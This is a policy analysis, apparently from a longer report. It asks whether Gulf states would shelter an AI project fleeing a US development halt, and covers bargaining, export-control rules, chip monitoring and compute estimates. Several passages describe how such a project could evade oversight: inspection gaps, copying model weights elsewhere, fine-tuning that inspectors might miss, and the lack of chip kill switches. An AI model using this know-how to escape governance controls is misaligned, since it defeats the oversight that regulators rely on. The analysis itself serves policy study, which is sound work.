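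This warning is about companies that remain free to work abroad. If Congress banned only the construction of data centers at home, an American developer could legally rent computers in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would not be defying anyone by providing them. Developers already do this for commercial reasons, although President Trump's threat to tax companies that build abroad may discourage them. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) calls that threat a new policy risk. A halt that forbade the work itself would be much harder to escape. Leahy and Alfour assume that moving abroad would be simple and do not ask whether the UAE would resist American demands. Their argument is good evidence that a badly drafted ban would push work toward the Gulf, but little evidence that the UAE would shelter a project the US had forbidden.

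Proponents cite an episode from OpenAI's early years as evidence that developers might really flee a US halt. The New Yorker reported the episode, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarizes it. After policy adviser Page Hedley presented ways to avoid an international AI arms race, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed that the company enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. The New Yorker named China and Russia among these powers, but no Gulf monarchy. It reported that executives liked the idea and dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says staff only discussed ways to encourage cooperation between countries.

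Leahy and Alfour treat the episode as a plan to move development abroad, which goes further than the reported facts. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described a scheme to make countries feel that they had to fund the company. If The New Yorker's account is right, some executives were willing to make governments compete for their work, and employees stopped them. A company fleeing a halt would need many of its employees to come along, so the employees' opposition is as important as the executives' willingness.

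A project might have more success starting a bidding war among the Gulf states than among world powers. Zalayat writes that the three compete for investment, companies and skilled workers, and Alexander finds no sign of a joint AI program. A ruler who doubted that a project was worth the trouble might still take it in if he thought a neighbor was about to.

### The partnerships a ruler would be risking

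The main reply to this case is that the rulers are pursuing their ambitions with American partners, and sheltering a fleeing project could destroy what they have built. At Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the buildings, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Alexander writes that bilateral agreements require the advanced American chips promised in 2025 to go into data centers that US companies run. A ruler could not secretly host a fleeing project at such a site.

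In the interview where he welcomed the sandbox idea, Al Olama said that all the UAE's technological foundations were tied to American companies and that this would not change soon, though the UAE would not rule out working with Chinese ones. The Middle East Institute's *Why US Should Build Data Centers Dubai and Riyadh* argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown a clear preference for American technology through their choice of partners and their investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

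This reply is convincing for two of the three motives. American customers are the most likely source of AI income in the next few years, and American companies would make the data centers worth defending. It is less convincing for sovereign AI, which the rulers want partly to protect themselves against the same partners. Even so, a ruler who sheltered the project would give up a growing supply of chips for one model and one team.

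After a broad halt, a ruler would have less to lose by sheltering the project. OpenAI could no longer use Stargate UAE to train more capable models, and the later phases of the site might never have a tenant. The partnerships would still have some value, since the data centers could go on running existing models for paying customers. But a ruler who had planned for a gigawatt of demand and now had empty buildings might reconsider the project's request.

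## The case that they would bargain

A project that Washington wants stopped is worth something to a Gulf ruler even if he has no use for its models, because he can ask Washington for something in return for his cooperation. Several analysts describe such bargaining as normal in the region. Zalayat writes that the Gulf states use their wealth and AI advantages to extract diplomatic and technological concessions from both China and the United States. The Week (2026) calls their policy "hedged alignment", in which they rely on American chips for the most advanced AI but keep other suppliers available.

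The threat behind such bargaining does not have to be fully credible. A study by Mohammed Alsudairi and Andrea Ghiselli, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), found that Saudi foreign policy commentators do not expect China to protect the Gulf. Even so, hinting at a turn to China helps Saudi Arabia win concessions from American officials.

These analysts are discussing chips, arms and trade, so it is an inference that a ruler would also bargain over a fleeing project. He could do so in at least four ways, only some of which would let the project keep working.

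### Reporting the project to Washington

The ruler's simplest trade is to tell US officials that the project has asked for refuge and request chips or arms in return. He risks no retaliation and does not have to host a training run. He could also present the disclosure as ordinary cooperation. The UAE and Qatar, for example, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, a US-led accord on safeguarding sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026).

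The July 2026 BIS rule gives some idea of what a Gulf ruler could get for helping Washington. BIS said it was recognizing Emirati support for US security interests, including the American campaign against Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI*. Besides advanced chips, the rule let the UAE buy certain military items without a license, and the UAE promised to match its own data centers with investment in American ones. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) finds that the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, but they went directly to the White House once the campaign had begun and Washington needed their help. A ruler who reported a fleeing project would also be offering help when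 Washington needed it.

Another ruler might not get terms as good as the UAE's. Just Security notes that the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoon may have helped it, and a different president might only thank a ruler for the information.

The reward would also be worth more to some states than to others. On paper, the UAE already has nearly everything it asked for. But The Jerusalem Post reports that G42 can count on buying chips freely for only nine months, so Abu Dhabi might ask for a longer guarantee. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have more to ask for. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek the same status as the UAE, but in November BIS restored license requirements for a group of countries that has long included Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

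Rivalry among the three states makes reporting a project to Washington more tempting. If a project approached all of them, the first to report it would get the credit, and the others would have little left to offer. A careful project would therefore approach only one ruler, and so could not get the three to bid against each other.

### Hosting the project with American consent

Qatar has hosted people whom the United States regards as enemies. A Qatari ambassador quoted by Egypt Independent said that the political office of Hamas opened in Doha in 2012 after Washington asked for an indirect channel to the group. The Taliban opened an office there in 2013, also at American request, according to the University of Navarra. Qatar hosted both offices while also hosting Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East.

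A ruler could make a similar offer about a fleeing project. If the team is determined to leave, Washington might rather have it in Doha, where American inspectors could visit, than in China. The comparison is limited, because the United States wanted the talks that the two offices were set up for, whereas a halt forbids the work the team wants to do. Washington would be more likely to consent to safety research, or to the use of existing models, than to a new training run.

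The US-Saudi nuclear agreement of July 2026 is a closer parallel, because the United States did accept an activity it had long opposed. That activity, uranium enrichment, makes fuel for reactors, but the same technology can make material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the agreement gives Saudi Arabia a path to enriching uranium up to 20 percent, possibly with American technology. It adds that a two-year study could lead to a plant on Saudi soil that Americans would build and operate. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could enter the sites the agreement covers at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there.

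The equivalent for AI would be a data center that Americans run and inspectors can enter, with the project allowed to work nowhere else. Critics of the nuclear agreement point out that its extra inspections apply only at sites where the two countries cooperate, not at undeclared ones. The same gap would be the main weakness of an AI agreement, and it would be more serious because someone could copy the model weights to another building in an afternoon. Inspectors would still have a good chance of noticing a large training run.

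### Taking the people but not the training

A ruler could also admit the researchers, invest in their company, and promise Washington that the researchers will not train anything the halt forbids. The UAE made a comparable promise in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment in its nuclear agreement with the United States, as J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* recounts. It later got its reactors, which South Korea built.

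Under this arrangement the host would be enforcing the halt, so it would not count as shelter. It would also fit what Gulf AI companies increasingly do. According to Just Security, most of their new deals apply existing technology. Aramco, for example, is working with IBM on industrial AI, and G42 is working with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools. Even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models. A government with these priorities would give up little by promising not to train new models.

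The project's leaders would probably dislike the arrangement, since they would have fled to continue the forbidden work, but many of their employees might accept it. In practice the ruler would be recruiting the staff and letting the project end, and Washington would mainly want proof that the staff were not secretly preparing a training run.

Saudi Arabia might refuse to make the promise. In the nuclear talks it would not permanently give up enrichment, and J Street writes that it insisted on keeping its full rights under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A Saudi ruler who saw advanced AI as a similar right might offer a pause of a year or two, but not a permanent commitment.

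### Playing for time

Saudi Arabia also gained by waiting in the nuclear talks, which lasted more than a decade. According to the Arms Control Association, earlier rounds stalled because Riyadh refused to accept more intrusive inspections or give up enrichment, and the Trump administration finally dropped both conditions. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the kingdom had long said it could work with China or Russia instead, and its nuclear company sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean firms. A ruler could reasonably conclude that he can win concessions from Washington by waiting and courting rival suppliers.

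But Washington can also demand more. In August the administration said its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia still depended on the kingdom joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have established relations with Israel, according to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). On December 1 the sponsors of a resolution to block the agreement expected a Senate vote within days, according to Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect later in December, but warns that the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

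American officials have also used delay in the chip trade. Under the UAE's preliminary agreement of May 2025, the country would import 500,000 advanced chips a year, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. Six months later the Commerce Department approved far fewer for G42, and Just Security writes that the department reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

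Delay does less harm to a nuclear program than to an AI project. Uranium in the ground keeps its value for ten years, but a model soon falls behind if developers elsewhere are free to improve theirs, and idle researchers take other jobs. Under a worldwide halt, the model would keep its lead for longer, so a ruler would lose less by waiting.

Much depends on whether the project keeps training during the talks. If the ruler allows that, he is sheltering it, whatever he calls the arrangement. Washington would presumably refuse to discuss terms until he switched the machines off, and the project would then probably lose value every month.

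### The cost of being seen to bargain

The main objection is that a state known to bargain over a halt would lose American trust, which it needs for its chips and its defense. Washington is already suspicious. In the Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* (2026), Elizabeth Dent argues that G42's past links to China, which the company has publicly renounced, raise questions that "diplomatic assurances cannot resolve". She wants independent checks on the company's operations, ownership and partnerships. If a ruler had demanded something in return for giving up a fleeing project, US officials would wonder whether he had kept a copy of the weights, and they would have a strong reason to ask for such checks at every data center in his country.

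How much bargaining would hurt a ruler depends on when he does it. He would look helpful, and could hope for a reward, if he told Washington about the project before admitting it, but he would look like a blackmailer if he installed it in a data center first and then demanded something in return. Washington might then threaten him, partly to discourage his neighbors from trying the same thing. American companies might also start moving their models out of his country.

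Experience suggests that Gulf states can bargain hard and still keep American support. The UAE won its new status in July despite years of American concern about its ties with China. Cinzia Bianco of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Middle East Eye that the UAE had only partly stepped back from China, which she took as a sign that the Emiratis "feel they can withstand any US pressure". However, Just Security warns that the July decision could be vulnerable if relations in the region shift or a new administration takes office. A Gulf state that lost American trust might therefore face the consequences years later, under a president who had no part in the original deal.

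Another weakness of bargaining is that Washington has little reason to make concessions to a ruler who would obviously refuse the project anyway. To get a good deal, he has to look as though he might really shelter it, and the more convincing he is, the more he alarms the people whose trust he needs. The July rule is a partial exception, since the United States was rewarding help it was already receiving.

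### When shelter would pay

A simple rule puts shelter, refusal and bargaining on one scale. It is only an illustration: none of the analysts above uses it, and the numbers are invented. Shelter pays if

qV − rL > B

Here *q* is the chance that the project runs usefully before someone stops it, and *V* is its value to the host if it does. *r* is the chance that the United States retaliates, and *L* is what the host would lose if it did. *B* is what the host gains by refusing or trading, whichever is better. Rearranging the rule shows that a project is worth sheltering only if *V* exceeds (*B* + *rL*) / *q*.

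Suppose first that the ruler is pessimistic. He thinks the project has a 20% chance of running usefully and that the United States is 80% likely to retaliate. The loss from retaliation is 100 and the gain from refusing or trading is 10. The project's value, V, must then exceed (10 + 80) / 0.2 = 450, which is four and a half times the loss from retaliation.

An optimistic ruler might put the chance of useful work at 50% and the chance of retaliation at 30%. With L still at 100 and B at 10, V must exceed (10 + 30) / 0.5, or 80, so he would accept some projects worth less than the loss he is risking. The table adds two mixed cases with the same L and B.

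| Chance of useful work (q) | Chance of retaliation (r) | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 450 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 80 |

A better American offer raises B and has the most effect when the project's prospects are poor. Each extra unit of B raises the required V by five units if q is 0.2, but by only two if q is 0.5. Washington could therefore dissuade a doubtful ruler with a fairly small offer, but would have to offer much more to change the mind of one who expected the project to succeed.

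The terms also vary with the grade of shelter. A few researchers with visas are very likely to do some useful work and unlikely to provoke much retaliation, but they are worth less than a finished model. A large training run could be worth far more, but its q is much lower and its r is higher.

Who controls the chips in the Gulf mainly affects q, because a host that cannot repair or replace them cannot keep a project running for long. L depends on how much the host relies on American military protection and access to Western markets. The outcomes of earlier American demands are the best guide to r and to the B that a ruler can expect from a trade. The kind of halt affects every term. A treaty signed by China would raise r and L, while a halt that stopped every other leading developer would raise V.

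The ruler will choose based on his own estimates of these figures, even if those estimates are wrong. If Bianco is right about Emirati confidence, Abu Dhabi may use a lower r than an American official would think sensible.

### Where the rule fails

Under the rule, a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. That poorly describes a ruler who thinks he could lose his throne if he lost American protection. He might refuse to take even a small chance of that, however valuable the project was. Fear for his survival could also lead him to accept the project. According to the Arms Control Association, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. If he came to see advanced AI in the same way, and believed that Iran or another enemy was about to get it, he might take in a project despite almost any risk.

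The chances r and q are also linked, because American retaliation would probably include cutting off chips and support, which would make the project less likely to run. The rule still gives the right average, but the two mixed cases in the table are misleading because they change one chance and hold the other fixed.

The pessimistic and optimistic rulers may disagree only about how likely the United States is to retaliate. Suppose both think the project has a 68% chance of doing useful work if the United States leaves it alone and an 8% chance if it retaliates. An 80% chance of retaliation then gives the pessimist a q of 0.2, and a 30% chance gives the optimist a q of 0.5. That disagreement alone would account for the difference between a required value of 450 and one of 80. A clear, early threat from Washington might therefore do more to prevent shelter than a generous offer would.

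A project's success could also provoke the retaliation that ends it, because one that works well is more likely to attract attention, especially if the host sells access to its model.

Finally, rulers may badly misjudge V. Zalayat points out that the Gulf states have a history of overambitious projects, including the planned Saudi city of NEOM, which the kingdom scaled back as it diverted resources to AI. An AI project would be harder to judge than a city, because its leaders would have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their next model could do and the host would have few experts to check their claims. Competition among the three states adds to the risk, since the ruler who offers the most is likely to be the one who most overestimates the project. Sensible refusals by Qatar and the UAE would not stop a project if Saudi Arabia's rulers believed its claims.

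## Who controls the computing power in the Gulf

A Gulf state that sheltered a fleeing project would need chips that the project could keep using after the US government objected. The United States has far more power over chips that Nvidia has yet to ship than over those already running in Abu Dhabi. US officials can stop a shipment with a letter, but they can restrict the use of an installed chip only through the people who run it and the companies that maintain it. The host would therefore depend heavily on the chips it had before the halt began.

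### The UAE's approved-entity list

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that determine what exporters can send them without a license. Until July 2026 the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or about missiles. That month's rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved the UAE from both groups to A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. BIS cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran among its reasons.

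Without a special provision, this change would have allowed almost unlimited chip exports to the UAE. BIS was then enforcing its license requirement for the most advanced chips mainly in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and it exempted any country that was also in A:5. So BIS wrote a separate requirement for the UAE alone. An exporter still needs a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, or to transfer them between users there, unless the final recipient and every end user are on the approved-entity list. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), stresses that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country.

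The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. It includes two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud business, Core42. It also includes eight American companies, whose subsidiaries are also approved: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI.

Anthropic is the most prominent developer missing from the list, and the rule gives no reason. Khazna, the country's main data center operator, is also missing. BIS promises only to look favorably on license applications for MGX, Khazna's co-owner. Anyone who ships chips to MGX still needs permission for each transaction, as Morgan Lewis points out.

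A team that broke away from a listed company would not inherit its place on the list. A listed company that moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi would presumably lose its place, since that part of the list is for companies with US headquarters. A newcomer can ask BIS for approval, but a fleeing project would then be seeking chips from the government it had fled. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

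The approval for government agencies is more generous, because it has no expiry date and the rule sets no limit on how many chips the agencies may receive. The UAE could lawfully build up a large stock of chips in its ministries before any halt, but it could not lawfully pass them to a project working for a ministry as a contractor.

Approved recipients also face limits on what they do with the chips. They are still subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licenses for certain uses and for users the government has singled out. Part 744 includes the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters cannot supply without a license. If BIS put a fleeing project on the Entity List, G42 could not lawfully give it chips without a license, even if G42 had received those chips without one.

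These rules are harder to apply to rented computer time, because no chip changes hands. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule from November, deals with one version of this problem. It restricts exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Californian project that had moved to Abu Dhabi would not fit either description, so a government that ordered a halt would have to write a similar restriction for fleeing projects.

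### How fast Washington could cut off new chips

BIS could write such a rule quickly. The July rule took effect on the day BIS released it, because export rules of this kind are exempt from the usual public notice and comment. BIS announced the remote access rule on November 15, and it was in force four days later. BIS could remove G42 or the UAE's own ministries from the list in the same way, and it could refuse new licenses for Saudi Arabia or Qatar without changing any rule.

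The remote access rule also suggests how the US might respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, or penalties on particular foreign companies. BIS aimed these threats at countries that let Chinese companies use American chips, but it could easily make the same threats over a fleeing project. The UAE would have the most to lose from a lower status because it has only just gained a higher one.

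BIS might not make the decision. According to its own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. The White House would probably also set chip policy in a dispute over a fleeing project, and a Gulf ruler who wanted an exception would know to go there first.

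### G42's April deadline

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says in its explanation of the rule that the two companies must apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. As Morgan Lewis notes, BIS has not defined what it means for an Emirati company to become American. It could mean a new headquarters, a new majority owner, or both. Morgan Lewis mistakenly puts the expiry 270 days after April 6, which is itself the 270th day after the rule took effect.

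This deadline probably helps explain G42's preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. A sale might preserve G42's free access to chips, but a ruler who wanted to shelter a project would then have to use another company or take G42 back by force.

If there is no sale and BIS does not renew the approval, G42's suppliers will need a license for every new shipment. G42 could keep using the chips it already had, because the approval covers deliveries and transfers, not continued use. The license requirement would badly hurt G42's business over a year or two, but it would do less to stop a single training run on existing machines.

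The best outcome for a fleeing project would be for BIS to renew the approval while G42 stayed in Emirati hands. Sheikh Tahnoon would then control a company that could buy advanced chips freely until Washington found out what they were for. But the UAE needs American goodwill to get that renewal, so early 2027 would be a particularly bad time for a project to ask for shelter.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

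Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's list. It is in group D:4, so exporters need a license to send it advanced AI chips. The November rule that Morrison Foerster describes changed little there in practice, because BIS had kept enforcing the license requirement for Saudi Arabia while an abandoned Biden-era rule was still formally in effect.

The main approval on record is still the one from November 19, 2025, which let Humain buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, a version of Blackwell. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the decision as a core part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy", which followed the president's visit to the Gulf that May. The approval capped purchases, so it does not show how many chips have arrived.

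The 27,000 chips in Humain's program with Nvidia would fit under that ceiling if they are of the approved type and Humain has not used up its allowance elsewhere. The bigger plans would exceed the ceiling. Hancock reports large-scale deployments should follow from the middle of 2027. The 500 MW data center that Musk announced with Humain would hold about 160,000 chips, more than four times the 2025 approval, if each chip needed as much power as those in the Nvidia program.

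Saudi Arabia would thus repeatedly need Washington's permission for most of the computing power it hopes to have. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out in 2025 that American officials who disliked the Gulf deals might slow down licenses, add security and monitoring conditions, or try to reopen whole agreements. If Riyadh took in a fleeing project, these officials would have a much stronger argument for doing so than they had in 2025.

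Less is on record about Qatar. The November 2025 decision covered Humain and G42, and the July rule applies only to the UAE. Qatar is in group D:4 like Saudi Arabia, so its suppliers face the same license requirement. The Nvidia chips Qatar had in January 2026 were older than Blackwell, so it would start from a weaker position than its neighbors if Washington stopped new deliveries.

### Who runs the chips already there

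The nationality of a data center's operator probably matters more than that of its owner. If the US government ordered OpenAI and Oracle, which operate Stargate UAE, to stop, the companies could shut down a training run within hours and lock or wipe the machines before Emirati engineers took over. The UAE would then own an expensive data center but would have to make its chips usable again before running anything on them.

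However, American companies may not run all of the UAE's best machines. The bilateral agreements that Alexander describes require American operators, but the July rule sets no such condition for G42 and Core42. If those two companies use their approval to install chips in their own data centers before April, the UAE will have some advanced computing that no American company can switch off. Chips that ministries buy could have the same effect.

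Humain seems to have more direct control in Saudi Arabia, since the Commerce Department approved it as the buyer and it is installing the machines as part of its own business. But 50 of the 84 MW in its Nvidia program are for an American customer, whose staff would presumably obey a halt. Qatar has less computing power, but much of it belongs to Ooredoo and other local companies, so a Qatari ruler might not have to force anyone out.

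American law still applies to chips that Emirati or Saudi engineers run. The July rule covers transfers within the UAE, so G42 would need a license to give a chip to an unapproved project even if it had owned the chip for a year. Morgan Lewis explains that General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids dealing with a controlled item while knowing that someone has violated the rules or is about to, and that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If G42 transferred the chip without a license, an engineer who knew this and repaired the chip, or a company that knew and supplied software for it, could also be breaking the law.

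Washington would probably find out. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software can verify where chips are and whether they are genuine, and that it already monitors more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites after delivery. G42's cloud business and Humain look like the kind of customer Nvidia has in mind, although it announced the requirement in response to smuggling into China.

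Official oversight is more limited than this suggests. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but the officer works with local authorities, who would be on the other side in a dispute over a fleeing project. An anonymous source told Reuters that investigators had traced organized chip smuggling to China from several countries, including the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. This means that American rules have not always determined where chips in the UAE end up, though it doesn't mean that the Emirati government approved of the smuggling.

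Detecting the work would also not be enough to stop it. Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring tool, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If a host physically held the chips and had working passwords and electricity, the United States could not shut the machines down remotely by any method it has made public.

### Whether a host could keep them running

A cluster cut off from American spare parts would probably keep working for some time, even though large clusters break down constantly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Only about half of those faults came from the chips or their memory. Even if every one of these had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost less than a tenth of its chips in a year at that rate.

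A host could therefore repair some machines with parts from others, and would probably still have most of its computing power after a year. It might run out of network equipment, cooling parts or power components sooner than chips, and would have to do without security updates and the manufacturer's help. These problems would probably slow a training run rather than end it.

Skilled people would be harder to replace. Meta's engineers kept their run going by restarting it after each failure and quickly finding the faulty part, which takes experience that few people in the Gulf have. The fleeing project's staff would help its host because they would know how to run a large cluster. A ruler who seized the machines without such a team would be much less likely to succeed in using them for training, though his own engineers could probably run a finished model.

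The lack of new chips would cause harm more slowly. A seized cluster couldn't grow, and it would become less competitive with each new generation of chips if developers elsewhere could still buy them. A ruler who thought one long training run would be enough might accept this, even though it would mean giving up a lasting AI industry.

### How large a training run the Gulf could host

Hancock gives figures of 27,000 chips and 84 MW for Humain's multi-phase program with Nvidia, which suggests roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE would support about 64,000 chips.

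Epoch AI's figures imply a higher number, about 100,000 GB300s. Epoch AI equates the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to about 253,000 H100s, and a GB300 does roughly two and a half times as much training arithmetic as an H100. Humain's 84 MW is an upper limit and may include room for expansion, which could account for the difference. The first phase of Stargate UAE should therefore hold about 64,000 to 100,000 chips.

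The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision that developers often use for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of this. At that rate, 64,000 chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The table applies the same assumptions to other amounts of hardware. Its first row leaves out the 50 MW meant for Humain's American customer.

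| Hardware | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's Nvidia program without the American customer (34 MW) | 11,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Humain's whole Nvidia program (84 MW) | 27,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| All the chips approved for Humain in 2025 | 35,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| First phase of Stargate UAE (200 MW) | 64,000–100,000 | 5–8 × 10²⁶ |

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the largest runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶. Leading developers no longer publish such figures. If the largest runs have kept growing four- or fivefold a year, one would now take roughly 2 × 10²⁷ operations. The first phase of Stargate UAE would need eight months to a year to match that, and the 11,000 chips in the table's first row would need almost six years.

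A project that brought its model weights, however, could train its existing model further on particular skills, such as programming or scientific research, with much less computing power than the original training run took. Even 11,000 chips could be useful for this. A halt that banned only very large training runs would still allow this work, and inspectors would find it harder to notice.

The Gulf's share of the world's computing should also grow. If the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE opens around January 2028, it could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations in about two months. In 2025 an unnamed US official expected that "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" might be in the UAE, according to Just Security. Iran's attacks have since made a single very large site less likely, and spreading the machines across the country would make one very large run harder. Still, a fleeing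 project would have a much better choice of hosts in 2029 than it has now.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

A host that lost access to American chips would probably turn to China. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were already present in the UAE in 2025, KSL reported. Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm took part in a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

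The main difficulty with Chinese chips is supply. Lawfare wrote in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were limited in how many chips they could make and how good those chips were, because export controls kept them from buying the most advanced manufacturing tools. Chinese AI developers want the same chips, so Beijing would have to take some away from its own companies. It might do that for a project it considered valuable enough, but it would presumably want a copy of the weights or some control over the work in return. A ruler who wanted sovereign AI would have little reason to like those terms.

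Switching to Chinese chips would also take time. Engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, find new errors, and learn how the new machines fail. This would be much easier for a finished model than for a large training run, so Chinese chips are a better substitute for the second grade of shelter than for the third.

A Gulf state that bought Chinese chips would lose much American goodwill. The American Security Project notes that Humain, like G42, has pledged to divest from China to win American trust and investment. BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could itself violate US export rules. A state that still had access to Nvidia's chips would be foolish to risk it for a smaller number of worse ones. But a host that Washington had already cut off would have little left to lose by buying Chinese chips, so American officials have a reason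 to threaten a cutoff before they impose one.

### Nvidia and Congress

All of this assumes that Nvidia would obey Washington, which became more certain in late 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. While he was out, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but to focus more on compliance and announce fewer large deals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the contracts were secure because they were based on agreements between governments.

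Huang's return removes some of the uncertainty about Nvidia's relations with Gulf leaders, whom he knows personally, but scrutiny of the company has continued. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also report that President Trump called Huang twice during his absence. Nvidia therefore has reason to preserve its good relations with Trump and placate a hostile Congress, and supplying a host country that had defied a US halt would probably anger both.

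Congress is also close to passing stricter controls. In July lawmakers moved to put three chip bills into the annual defense bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 the banking committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include them (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bills have a good chance of becoming law. Congress could still drop them from the bill, as it did with a similar measure last year after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

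The bills are mainly about China, but they would affect the Gulf too. Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make companies track where exported AI chips are, or monitor inventories of them. A law would be harder to drop than Nvidia's own tracking policy, which could change with the company's management or commercial interests. Under such a law, American officials would have a better chance of learning within days that a Gulf government had moved chips to a site for a fleeing project.

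The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. According to Faisal, it would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other sales of advanced chips. If that power extends to the Gulf, it would matter more to Saudi Arabia and Qatar than to the UAE, where approved buyers don't need licenses. Congress might then be able to stop the next chip shipment to Saudi Arabia even if the president wanted to overlook a Saudi decision to shelter a project.

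The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. If the act works as intended, Chinese factories will produce fewer advanced chips than they otherwise would, and China will have fewer to spare for a Gulf state that has lost its American supply.

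## What US military protection is worth to them

A host that kept its chips running after an American cutoff would still have to defend them from missiles and drones, and all three states rely heavily on the United States for that defense. A ruler considering a fleeing project would want to know whether Washington might withdraw its protection and how much worse off he would be without it. The written promises don't settle either question, because a president could abandon any of them without asking Congress.

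### What the United States has promised

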